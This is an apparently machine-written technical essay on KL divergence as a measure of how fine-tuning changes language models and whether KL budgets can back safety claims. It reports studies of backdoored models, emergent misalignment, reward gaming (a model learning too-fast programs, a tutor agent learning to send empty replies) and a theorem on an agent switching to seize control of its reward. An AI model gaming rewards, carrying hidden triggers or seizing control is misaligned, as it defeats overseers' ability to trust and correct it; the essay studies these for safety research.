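Reasoning models write a long trace before the answer, and every token of the trace can add to the sequence-level KL. Write *z* for the trace and *y* for the answer. The chain rule splits the total in two:

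$$\mathrm{KL}(z,y)=\mathrm{KL}(z)+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y\mid z)\big]$$

If the two models differ by 0.1 nats at each of 3,000 trace tokens, the trace contributes 300 nats to the KL divergence. The answer could contribute close to zero, because both models may draw the same answer from the same trace.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* to explain large divergences in models converted into reasoning models. They measured KL(tuned || reference) in nats per response for four 1.5B models, using the k1 estimator on whole responses from the tuned model. The reference is the pretrained base, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the instruction-tuned model and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for the other three.

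| Tuned model | News questions, exact answer only | Moral verdicts, "wrong" or "not wrong" | Toxic text to continue in about 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| GRPO (DeepScaleR) | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
| SFT on reasoning traces (s1.1) | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |
| Distillation (DeepSeek-R1-Distill) | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |

The last two columns are for neutral instructions. Jailbreaks and other instructions changed the values by less than 30%. The GRPO row doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because DeepScaleR started from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model. This may be why the two rows are so similar.

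Length could explain much of the last column. The GRPO model's KL of 346 nats is about 15 times that of the instruction-tuned model, so the two would have the same KL per token if the GRPO model's responses were also 15 times as long. The table doesn't include response lengths, so we can't check this from the table. The first column is hard to explain if the GRPO model wrote a long trace on every prompt, because its KL on news questions was lower than the instruction-tuned model's. On those questions, it must have either written short responses or differed very little per token from the reference model.

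The models with the largest divergences also produced more toxic text. On the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 11.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about 23 for the GRPO and distilled models, and 40 for the SFT model. Their KL values follow broadly the same order. Kini and colleagues treat KL as a warning sign rather than a cause, which seems right for a comparison of so few models.

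Reporting KL by position avoids some of the problems with totals, but *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) warns that absolute token positions can mislead when reasoning traces vary in length. An average at token 2,000 includes only responses at least that long, which may come from harder prompts. Token 2,000 may also be halfway through one response and at the end of another. Dividing each response into tenths makes it easier to compare the same stage across responses.

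Reporting only the KL of the answer given the trace can hide changes in what users see. If training taught a model to write traces that conclude it should refuse, the reference model would probably refuse too when given the same trace, and the divergence on the answer would be near zero. A fairer test is to let each model write its own trace and then compare the answers.

### Controls that separate style from substance

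Researchers can try to remove style's contribution to a KL value in several ways, but each may also remove some real changes in behaviour, because a refusal or a hedge is both a matter of style and a decision about what to say.

**Use a prompted base model as the reference.** This adapts the URIAL test to KL. Let *c* be a prompt that demonstrates the style. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{c})+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid c,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

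The last term is the part of the divergence that the prompt accounts for. If the KL is 60 nats without the prompt and 15 with it, the prompt accounts for 45. The term can be negative if the prompt makes the tuned model's responses less likely.

This control removes different things depending on what the prompt contains. With five more examples, including one about safety, URIAL raised Llama-2-7b's safety score from 4.29 to 4.97. Measuring KL against that prompted model would mean counting much of the tuned model's caution as style. A prompt can also bring out an ability, as the two-token cues did, so the part of the divergence it explains isn't necessarily stylistic. Comparing a prompt that shows only formatting with one that also shows refusals would indicate how much of the difference comes from each.

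Chat models are trained with special tokens around each turn. If the tuned model gets these tokens and the base model gets plain text, the KL includes the effect of the different inputs. Giving both models the same input, including the chat template, fixes this, although a base model may behave oddly after tokens that were rare in its pretraining data.

The tokens that end a response can also add a lot to the divergence. If the tuned model ends every answer with a token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token alone adds 13.8 nats, more than the 13.4 nats that Kini and colleagues measured for instruction tuning on news questions. Leaving out the end token removes this contribution, but the measurement then misses what the model learned about when to stop. Removing the whole template is riskier, because training can tie a behaviour to the template's tokens,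 and the behaviour may not appear without them.

A third model could rewrite both models' responses as plain paragraphs of similar length. Neither original model wrote the rewritten text, so researchers can't use it to estimate KL. They have to compare the content of the two sets instead, for example by listing the claims in each.

A rewriter may also change the content. If it turns "this may be safe for most adults" into "this is safe for adults", it removes a hedge that the tuned model had learned to include. It may correct mistakes or tone down harmful advice. Shortening the answers may drop the extra information that Lake and colleagues found in longer responses.

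Researchers can report KL by token type, adding up the per-token KL separately for headings, connecting words, names, numbers and other token types. The groups sum to the original total, so this control discards none of the KL unless someone ignores a group.

Ignoring the connecting words would be a mistake, because changing them can change what a response does or claims. Suppose the base model usually starts its reply to a dangerous request with "Here is" and the tuned model starts with "I cannot". Nearly all of the KL may then be on two common words, even though the tuned model refuses a request that the base model would usually fulfill. "Not" is also a common word, and it can reverse a factual claim.

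**One option is to measure KL only on factual spans.** *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model trained with reinforcement learning to make fewer false claims. The reference was Gemma-3-12B-IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. Both models wrote long factual answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, marked the claims in each answer as supported or unsupported. The team then averaged the per-token KL separately over the tokens in each kind of claim.

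| Text and direction | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's answers, KL(reference \|\| tuned) | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Tuned model's answers, KL(tuned \|\| reference) | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

KL was 31% higher on unsupported claims in the reference model's answers and 24% higher in the tuned model's. The paper's main text gives a range of 10% to 20% and notes large variation between training runs. Prasad and colleagues see the gap as evidence that training changed the model mainly where it was making things up.

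The gap between supported and unsupported claims could also come from uncertainty. A model is probably less certain when it invents a detail than when it recalls one, and *Nudging* found that base and tuned models disagree most where the base model is uncertain. Training unrelated to factual accuracy might therefore produce a similar gap. One way to test this is to compare supported and unsupported claims on which the reference model was equally uncertain.

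Other checks suggest that style wasn't the main change in this case. The tuned model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer against 63.6 for the reference, and Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time, so the answers hadn't simply become shorter or more cautious. Without such checks, measuring KL only on factual spans could miss much of what changed. A refusal may contain no factual claims, and the words "I'm not sure" fall outside the claim they qualify. If the tuned model learns to leave out a doubtful claim, its answers no longer contain a span for that claim. Prasad and colleagues reduce this last problem by also measuring KL on the reference model's answers.

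All five controls can hide a change in refusals or hedges, so researchers should count both separately in the original responses. Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of a certain kind of request and the tuned model refuses 60%. That change requires a KL of at least 0.75 nats, by the data-processing bound. It would be invisible in a total that included several hundred nats from longer reasoning, but a count of refusals would show it immediately.

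## When a small divergence misses a large change in behaviour

A tuned model can behave very differently from its base in some situations while the measured KL stays close to zero. This can happen if the new behaviour appears in only a small share of responses, if it appears only on prompts that nobody tested, or if it depends on a few tokens in a long response.

### A behaviour in 1% of responses

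Suppose the tuned model gives harmful advice in 1% of its responses to a prompt, and the base model does so with probability e⁻³⁰, or about once in ten trillion responses. The models are otherwise the same, so each ordinary response is 0.99 times as likely under the tuned model as under the base. The two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{base}\,\|\,\mathrm{tuned})\approx-\log 0.99=0.010$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{tuned}\,\|\,\mathrm{base})\approx0.01\log\frac{0.01}{e^{-30}}+0.99\log 0.99=0.244$$

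Both are smaller than the 0.37 nats in the yes/no example, where training only raised the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9.

The measured value can be even lower. A sample of 200 responses from the tuned model has a 13% chance of containing no harmful advice. Every response in such a sample has a log-ratio of −0.010, so k1 averages −0.010 and k3, computed on whole responses, averages 0.00005. Since all the values are identical, the calculated standard error is zero. If the sample contains one harmful response, k1 averages 0.117 instead.

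Computing the exact per-token KL sometimes solves this problem. Suppose every harmful response starts with a word that has a probability of e⁻³⁰ under the base model and 1% under the tuned model. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate is then 0.244 nats from any single response, because it uses the full next-token distribution, which includes that word even if the software never draws it. But if harmful responses start in the same way as ordinary ones, the distributions differ only later, in text that the sample may not contain.

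### Invented and dropped behaviours

Li and colleagues call this kind of change "mode invention". They describe the tuned model as a mixture that responds like the base model with probability 1 − ε and shows a new behaviour with probability ε. The tuned model's probability for any response is then at least 1 − ε times the base model's, so KL(base || tuned) can't exceed −log(1 − ε). This limit is the same however strange or harmful the new behaviour is.

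KL(tuned || base) has no such limit. It keeps growing as the behaviour becomes less likely under the base model, but it grows slowly when the behaviour is rare in the tuned model. In the 1% example, making the harmful advice a million times less likely under the base model adds only 0.14 nats.

Li and colleagues use normal distributions to illustrate the difference between the two directions of KL divergence. When they moved 5% of the probability to a new peak six standard deviations away, KL(base || tuned) was 0.0505 nats and KL(tuned || base) was 0.704 nats. In the reverse case, where the base has two peaks and the tuned distribution keeps only one, KL(base || tuned) was 8.31 nats and KL(tuned || base) was 0.689 nats.

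Dropping a behaviour can be as harmful as adding one. Suppose the base model recommends seeing a doctor in 10% of its answers to a medical question, and the tuned model almost never does. If nothing else changes, KL(tuned || base) is about 0.105 nats. Someone reading the tuned model's answers would have to notice that the recommendation was missing. The change would be much easier to find by sampling answers from the base model and scoring them with both models, because every answer with the recommendation would have a large log-ratio.

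The direction also matters in trained models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on one reward at a time, either for correct mathematics answers or for responses shorter than 200 tokens. They then estimated the KL in nats per token on 256 held-out prompts.

| Reward | KL(tuned \|\| base) | KL(base \|\| tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Short responses | 4.18 | 0.15 |

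The model rewarded for brevity changed less than the model rewarded for correct answers when measured by KL(base || tuned), but about four times as much when measured by KL(tuned || base). Li and colleagues explain that the base model's text almost never includes the new behaviour, so the behaviour has little effect on KL(base || tuned).

This result depends on dividing by length. Li and colleagues note that a model trained on a reward like brevity may write nine-token responses, while one trained for correctness writes hundreds of tokens. A nine-token response at 4.18 nats per token totals 38 nats, and a 300-token solution at 1.01 nats per token totals about 300. The total KL(tuned || base) per response could therefore also make the brevity model look less changed.

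KL(tuned || base) can also be small if the base model already shows the unwanted behaviour often. In Li and colleagues' programming experiment, 64% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs initially stopped within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct solution. The team then trained the model with one reward for correct programs and an equal reward for stopping that quickly. Afterwards, 98% of its programs stopped within 3 milliseconds, and the share of problems it solved within four attempts fell from 17.6% to zero. By the data-processing bound, a rise from 64% to 98% requires a KL of only about 0.37 nats per response.

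### A change on one prompt in 100,000

Averaging over prompts can hide harmful behaviour, just as it hid the 128-bit key. Suppose training produces a KL divergence of 50 nats on one prompt in 100,000 and none on the others. The average KL is then only 0.0005 nats.

A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no affected prompts. If it contains one, the average divergence over the set is 0.05 nats, 100 times the true value. A researcher would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt.

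Such a change could still affect many people. If a service answers ten million requests a day and those requests resemble the test prompts, about 100 a day will trigger the changed behaviour. The number could be much higher if people deliberately ask for that behaviour.

### Looking for a planted behaviour

A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase that someone linked to a different behaviour during training. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried to use KL to detect a backdoor in a model that refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

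The researchers compared 313 harmful requests, the same requests with the trigger added, and 313 harmless requests with similar sentence structure. For each request, they recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They then sampled requests from two sets at a time and calculated the median KL divergence between the first-token distributions.

KL divergence was not a reliable sign of the backdoor. It was much smaller between harmless requests and triggered harmful ones than between harmless requests and ordinary harmful ones. This was because the model usually started its refusals with "Sorry", but often started its replies to both harmless and triggered requests with "Sure".

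This trial compared different prompts within one model. Comparing a backdoored model with its base on the same triggered request might give a much larger KL if the base model refuses such requests, but the test set would already need to include the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan had more success with a method based on the models' weights. They find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, then flag any conversation in which the model's internal activity along those directions is outside its usual range. The method flagged more than 99% of triggered responses in seven of nine set-ups, 93% in another and 67% in the last. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Because it runs while people are using the model, it can catch a trigger the first time someone uses it. Like KL, however, it can't find a backdoor when auditing a model in advance if none of the test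 conversations contain the trigger.

### A decision made in a few tokens

Suppose an AI agent writes 2,000 tokens for each task, and one of those tokens determines whether it deletes a user's files without asking. Raising the probability of deletion from 1% to 50% requires a KL of at least 1.6 nats, which is 0.0008 nats per token when averaged over all 2,000. Huan and colleagues measured an average of 0.084 nats per token after reinforcement learning on mathematics, about 100 times as much. A change of 0.0008 would be very hard to notice in such an average.

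The KL at the position where the agent decides would be much easier to see, but so would the KL from a harmless formatting change. To tell them apart, a researcher could replace the token at that position, as in the token-swapping experiments, and check whether the agent still deletes the files.

### Harmful training that spreads to other topics

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which training on code with deliberate security flaws led a model to suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question. KL divergence measured only on coding prompts couldn't reveal this change.

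Researchers have tried to limit the spread by adding a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss, and they have calculated it on different data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues calculated the penalty on a small set of alignment examples separate from the training task. In their mathematics experiment, this set covered only one situation, in which a user states the wrong capital of a country and the assistant corrects the mistake.

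"Selective Generalization: Improving Capabilities While Maintaining Alignment" compared seven ways of preventing emergent misalignment and similar side effects. A KL penalty on alignment examples worked better than more sophisticated methods, while adding the examples to the training data wasn't enough to prevent misalignment. A likely reason is that training on the examples teaches the model to produce those particular answers, while the penalty keeps its probabilities for every possible next token close to the reference model's. All the methods involved a trade-off between improving capabilities and preserving alignment.

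Kaczér and colleagues instead calculated the penalty on the harmful training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of flawed code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The reference was the same model before this training. They asked the tuned models eight open-ended general questions, each in three formats, and questions on the topic of the training data. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the table gives the percentage it rated misaligned but coherent.

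| Training data | General questions, no penalty | With KL penalty | Same-topic questions, no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by more than 90% on all four datasets, though each figure comes from a single run. It also cut misaligned answers on the training topic by 31% to 62%, so part of its effect came from making the model learn less from the data. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because they want a provider's customers to be able to train models to behave in unusual but fairly harmless ways.

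The penalty could also block harmless learning. In one task, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which the operators had swapped meanings. On the three harder levels, it scored between 30% and 38% after ordinary training, but no more than 1% after training with the penalty. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent a model from learning an unfamiliar task, though. The model also answered questions in Faroese badly before training, and it scored slightly higher on them when trained with the penalty than without it.

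The most effective method overall was to mix in 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. This reduced misalignment on general questions to between 0.3% and 1.5%, while the model learned the narrow task about as well as before. This result seems to conflict with Azarbal and colleagues' finding that adding alignment data wasn't enough, but the way the examples were selected may explain the difference.

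Even a KL penalty that works may not protect the model during later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty. A low KL at the end of penalised training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave after further fine-tuning.

### What improves detection

Measuring KL divergence in both directions helps catch both added and dropped behaviour. It requires samples from both models, and either measurement can still miss a rare behaviour if the sample doesn't contain it.

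Researchers should report the prompts and token positions with the highest KL as well as the average, but they need to allow for noise. In the earlier example of a mild style change, the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response averages 100 nats with a standard deviation of about 13. An extra 25 nats from harmful advice wouldn't stand out, because noise alone would put the largest of 1,000 such log-ratios about 43 nats above the average. The exact per-token KL has no such noise in this example, because it is 0.1 nats at every position. In general, researchers should draw new responses to the highest-scoring prompts to check that their KL is high.

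It helps to choose prompts that allow the behaviour to appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) started with 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. An average over all 2,000 would have included many prompts that were unlikely to produce harmful behaviour.

The effect also varies among suitable prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but uneven across test questions. They could predict a model's alignment scores after harmful fine-tuning from its internal activity on the questions beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that the harmfulness of the answers correlated with the prompts' distance from the training data in the base model's internal representations. Developers could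 use either measure to choose test prompts, but they should still include a broad sample in case the prediction is wrong.

Counting harmful responses tests the behaviour directly and gives a result that is much easier to interpret than a KL value. If none appear in 299 independent responses, the rate on those prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 responses, again with none harmful.

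A researcher who knows what the behaviour looks like can also write an example and score it with both models, instead of waiting for the tuned model to produce one. In the 1% example, a harmful response would have a log-ratio of about 25 nats if training kept the relative probabilities of different harmful responses the same. Scoring a harmless response of similar length and style would help show how much of the log-ratio comes from style.

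Behavioural tests need controls too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length within the training data. After the researchers removed those differences while keeping the meaning the same, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

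## Whether a KL budget can support a safety claim

A KL budget is an upper limit on KL(tuned || reference) for a whole response. A developer who has solved the measurement problems and knows that a tuned model stays within its budget might argue that the model is safe because it is close to a safe reference model. For most harms, this argument works only if the budget is far too small for useful training or the reference model almost never causes the harm.

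### What a budget rules out

The case for KL budgets is that they limit how far tuning can raise an event's probability. If the reference model gives an event zero probability, so does every tuned model with a finite KL(tuned || reference). If the event is merely unlikely, tuning can make it more likely, but making a one-in-a-million event certain takes at least 13.8 nats.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, compare a KL limit with a limit on total variation distance. A total variation limit lets training move a fixed amount of probability anywhere, so a limit of 0.05 would let a one-in-a-trillion event rise to 5%. They prove that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under this limit, which is the wrong result if the reward is faulty. Raising an event's probability to 5% takes more KL the rarer the event was, and starting from one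 in a trillion it takes about 1.2 nats.

The guarantee about impossible events rarely applies to language models, which give every token some probability unless truncation removes it. For events that are possible under the reference model, the bound derived earlier gives the highest probability that a KL budget permits. The table applies this bound to an event that the reference model produces once in a million responses. The last column shows a different limit, under which no response may exceed its probability under the reference model by more than a fixed factor. That factor is e raised to the budget, which makes the two limits comparable.

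| Budget, in nats per response | Highest probability under the KL budget | Highest probability under the ratio limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | about 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 | about 76% | 2.2% |

With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, a service that answers a million requests a day could go from one harmful response a day to about 12,000. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective reaches this limit if the reward is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for all others. If the reward is unrelated to the harm, the probability of harm may hardly change, but a safety claim can't rest on that, because the budget is meant to protect against a wrong reward.

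A developer who starts from an acceptable risk needs a very small budget. Keeping the one-in-a-million event below one in 1,000 requires a budget of about 0.006 nats per response, and keeping it below one in 100,000 requires about 0.000014. A 10-nat budget can keep a harm below one in 10,000 only if the reference model's probability for it is about $e^{-100{,}000}$ or less. That is roughly the chance of writing one particular 8,500-token text by picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 130,000.

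### Limiting the largest ratio

KL is an average over responses, so a KL budget can allow large changes in the probabilities of rare ones. A limit on the largest probability ratio applies to every response, however rare.

Quantilization is a way of choosing actions within a limit of this kind. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the worry was that an agent maximising a goal will ignore whatever the goal leaves out, as when an agent trying to make money on the stock market doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

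A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction *f*, and samples from those in their original proportions. No action becomes more than 1/*f* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If *f* is 1%, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most one in 10,000.

The quantilizer's KL from the trusted distribution is log(1/*f*), or 4.6 nats for *f* = 1%, but a KL budget of that size also allows many distributions that a quantilizer could never produce. Best-of-*n* sampling is closer to quantilization, because it can't make any response more than *n* times as likely as it is under the reference model. With *n* = 1,000, the one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 1,000, while another model with the same KL, 5.9 nats, could produce it 48% of the time.

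A ratio limit also has drawbacks. If the reference model completes a task once in a million attempts, making success certain requires a limit of at least a million, which would also allow a one-in-a-million harm to become certain. The limit has to cover the agent's whole sequence of actions, because doubling the probability at each of 20 decisions makes the whole sequence about a million times more likely. Sampling can't confirm that the limit holds, because a single unseen response could exceed it.

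### Close to the imitator but not to the people

Even a tight KL budget supports a safety claim only to the extent that the reference model is safe. A pretrained model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and a developer may trust those people never to do a particular harmful thing. Cohen and colleagues ask whether keeping a model close to this imitation also keeps it close to the people themselves.

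A small KL(tuned || base) doesn't show that the tuned model behaves like people, even though pretraining makes KL(people || base) small. KL(people || base) hardly penalises the base model for doing things people never do. Suppose people never take an action, and the base model takes it 1% of the time but otherwise matches them. KL(people || base) is then only 0.01 nats. A tuned model identical to the base has a KL(tuned || base) of zero, but its KL(tuned || people) is infinite. With a budget of 1 nat for KL(tuned || base), the tuned model could take the action about 36% of the time.

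The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows why the problem remains even for an ideal imitator, which might be expected to rule out what people never do. This imitator assigns a probability to every policy that a computer program could follow, starting with higher probabilities for policies with shorter programs. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the actions of trusted people.

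Now add an agent that maximises some utility *U* and has a KL budget relative to the imitator. Let *E* be an event that has never happened before, and write *K* for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. When *E* first happens, there is a policy that achieves nearly the highest possible utility and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\;\le\;\Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

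Here *v* is the utility the policy has to exceed, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and *d* is a small constant for the rest of the code. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit. The proof supports the tighter one.) The proof has four steps:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with utility above *v*.
2. Take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, and make a copy that agrees with it until *E* happens and then switches to the policy from step 1.
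3. The copy's program is at most Δ bits longer, so the imitator's initial belief in it is at least 2^−Δ times its belief in the original.
4. Because *E* has never happened, the original and the copy predicted every past action equally well, so no amount of past data can favour the original. When *E* happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief is on the switch.

If the imitator already gives a policy probability 2^−Δ, an agent can switch to that policy entirely while adding at most Δ log 2 nats of KL divergence. If Δ is 20 bits, this limit is about 13.9 nats. The switch adds to the divergence only once, and the agent can then follow the new policy for the rest of its lifetime. Before switching, it can behave exactly like the imitator, which adds no divergence.

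The theorem matters for safety if nearly optimal behaviour is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the system that issues it. A very short program can specify a goal such as "maximise the sum of rewards", so *K*(*U*) is small. The bound doesn't depend on what the people the imitator watched would do, so it holds even if they would certainly never seize control.

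It also doesn't depend directly on how much data the imitator has seen. With more data, the simple events have mostly happened already, so the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe budget could grow only extremely slowly with more training data. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

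### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same weakness in a real model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the teacher's reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

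The team first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy that can't exceed a given total KL for the episode, and raised this budget gradually during training. They ran three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

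The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are short enough that many fit into one episode. The agent used much of its budget early, on the first empty messages. Once the transcript contained a few of them, Mixtral predicted more, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The agent also used some of its budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A 10-nat budget was too small to force silence every time, but the agent used almost all of it to make silence more likely.

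GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero. The 95% margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
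| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A model within 10 nats of the reference model can always do something that the reference model does only once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. They didn't measure this, and nobody has the true distribution needed to do so. Broken or empty transcripts may also make silent teachers more common in web text than in real classrooms.

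They also made the conversations longer while keeping the total budget the same, which lowers the KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Lowering the KL per token therefore did not make the agent behave more like the base model, and they advise developers to count total KL instead. Over the whole 256-token transcript, 20 nats is about 0.08 nats per token, close to the average that Huan and colleagues measured on mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning.

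The experiment is small and tests only part of the theory. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian one. Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the unprecedented event that triggers the switch. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whether or not it was optimal. The result does support the narrower claim that a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats didn't stop training from making a model's behaviour clearly worse, though the only damage here was a rude teacher.

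### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead of the divergence. Their cautious imitator keeps a set of still-plausible hypotheses about how the trusted people act, and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it. If the set has two hypotheses, and one gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 while the other gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.6, the imitator gives "yes" 0.4 and "no" 0.3. It asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

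If the true description of the trusted people is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. KL(tuned || cautious imitator) is then at least as large as KL(tuned || people), so a budget relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. The imitator gives zero probability to anything the people would never do, so a tuned model that stays within the budget can't do it either. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for dropping a hypothesis is low enough. A lower threshold keeps more hypotheses and leads to more requests for help, though these requests become rarer over time.

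This would fix the problem with the reference, but the event bound would be just as loose. If the trusted people do something harmful one time in a million, a 10-nat budget still allows the model to do it up to 76% of the time. The method is also still theoretical, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake would be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

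In the forum discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, and some of those steps may look nothing like what a person would do. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They aim for a system that avoids catastrophe and does somewhat better than people, not for the best possible performance.

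### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail because of errors in the reward, even if the reference model is perfectly safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of a response and *X* is the error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare among the reference model's responses.

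A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in *x*. For any heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL from the reference as small as one likes. To construct one, pick a very high threshold *t* and raise the share of responses with rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*. These responses contribute at least *c* to the average reward, however high the threshold. The KL is roughly

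$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

If the chance of a reward above *t* is *t*⁻³, the logarithm grows more slowly than *c*/*t* shrinks, so the KL goes to zero as *t* increases. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm grows as fast as *t*, so the KL stays near *c*. The table shows the KL when *c* is 10.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it after training | KL if the tail is *t*⁻³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
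|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the true value *V* is light-tailed, a small KL can raise its average only slightly, so nearly all of the extra reward must come from error. The model answers like the reference almost every time and rarely produces something with an extremely high score, so its outputs may give little sign of a problem.

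The result is better when the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent and both light-tailed. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(*U*/β), which is exp(*V*/β) times exp(*X*/β). Because of independence, the error factor has the same average at every level of true value, so the reweighting still favours better responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, if *V* has no upper limit. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(*X*/β) is infinite for every β and no optimum exists.

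A hard KL budget doesn't clearly help. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy case in which a model can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. They argue that once reward is high and the budget is used up, the model gains most by giving up quality and making the rare exploits more extreme. They think the true value would probably be no better than the reference model's, but they don't prove it.

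### What the reward models' tails looked like

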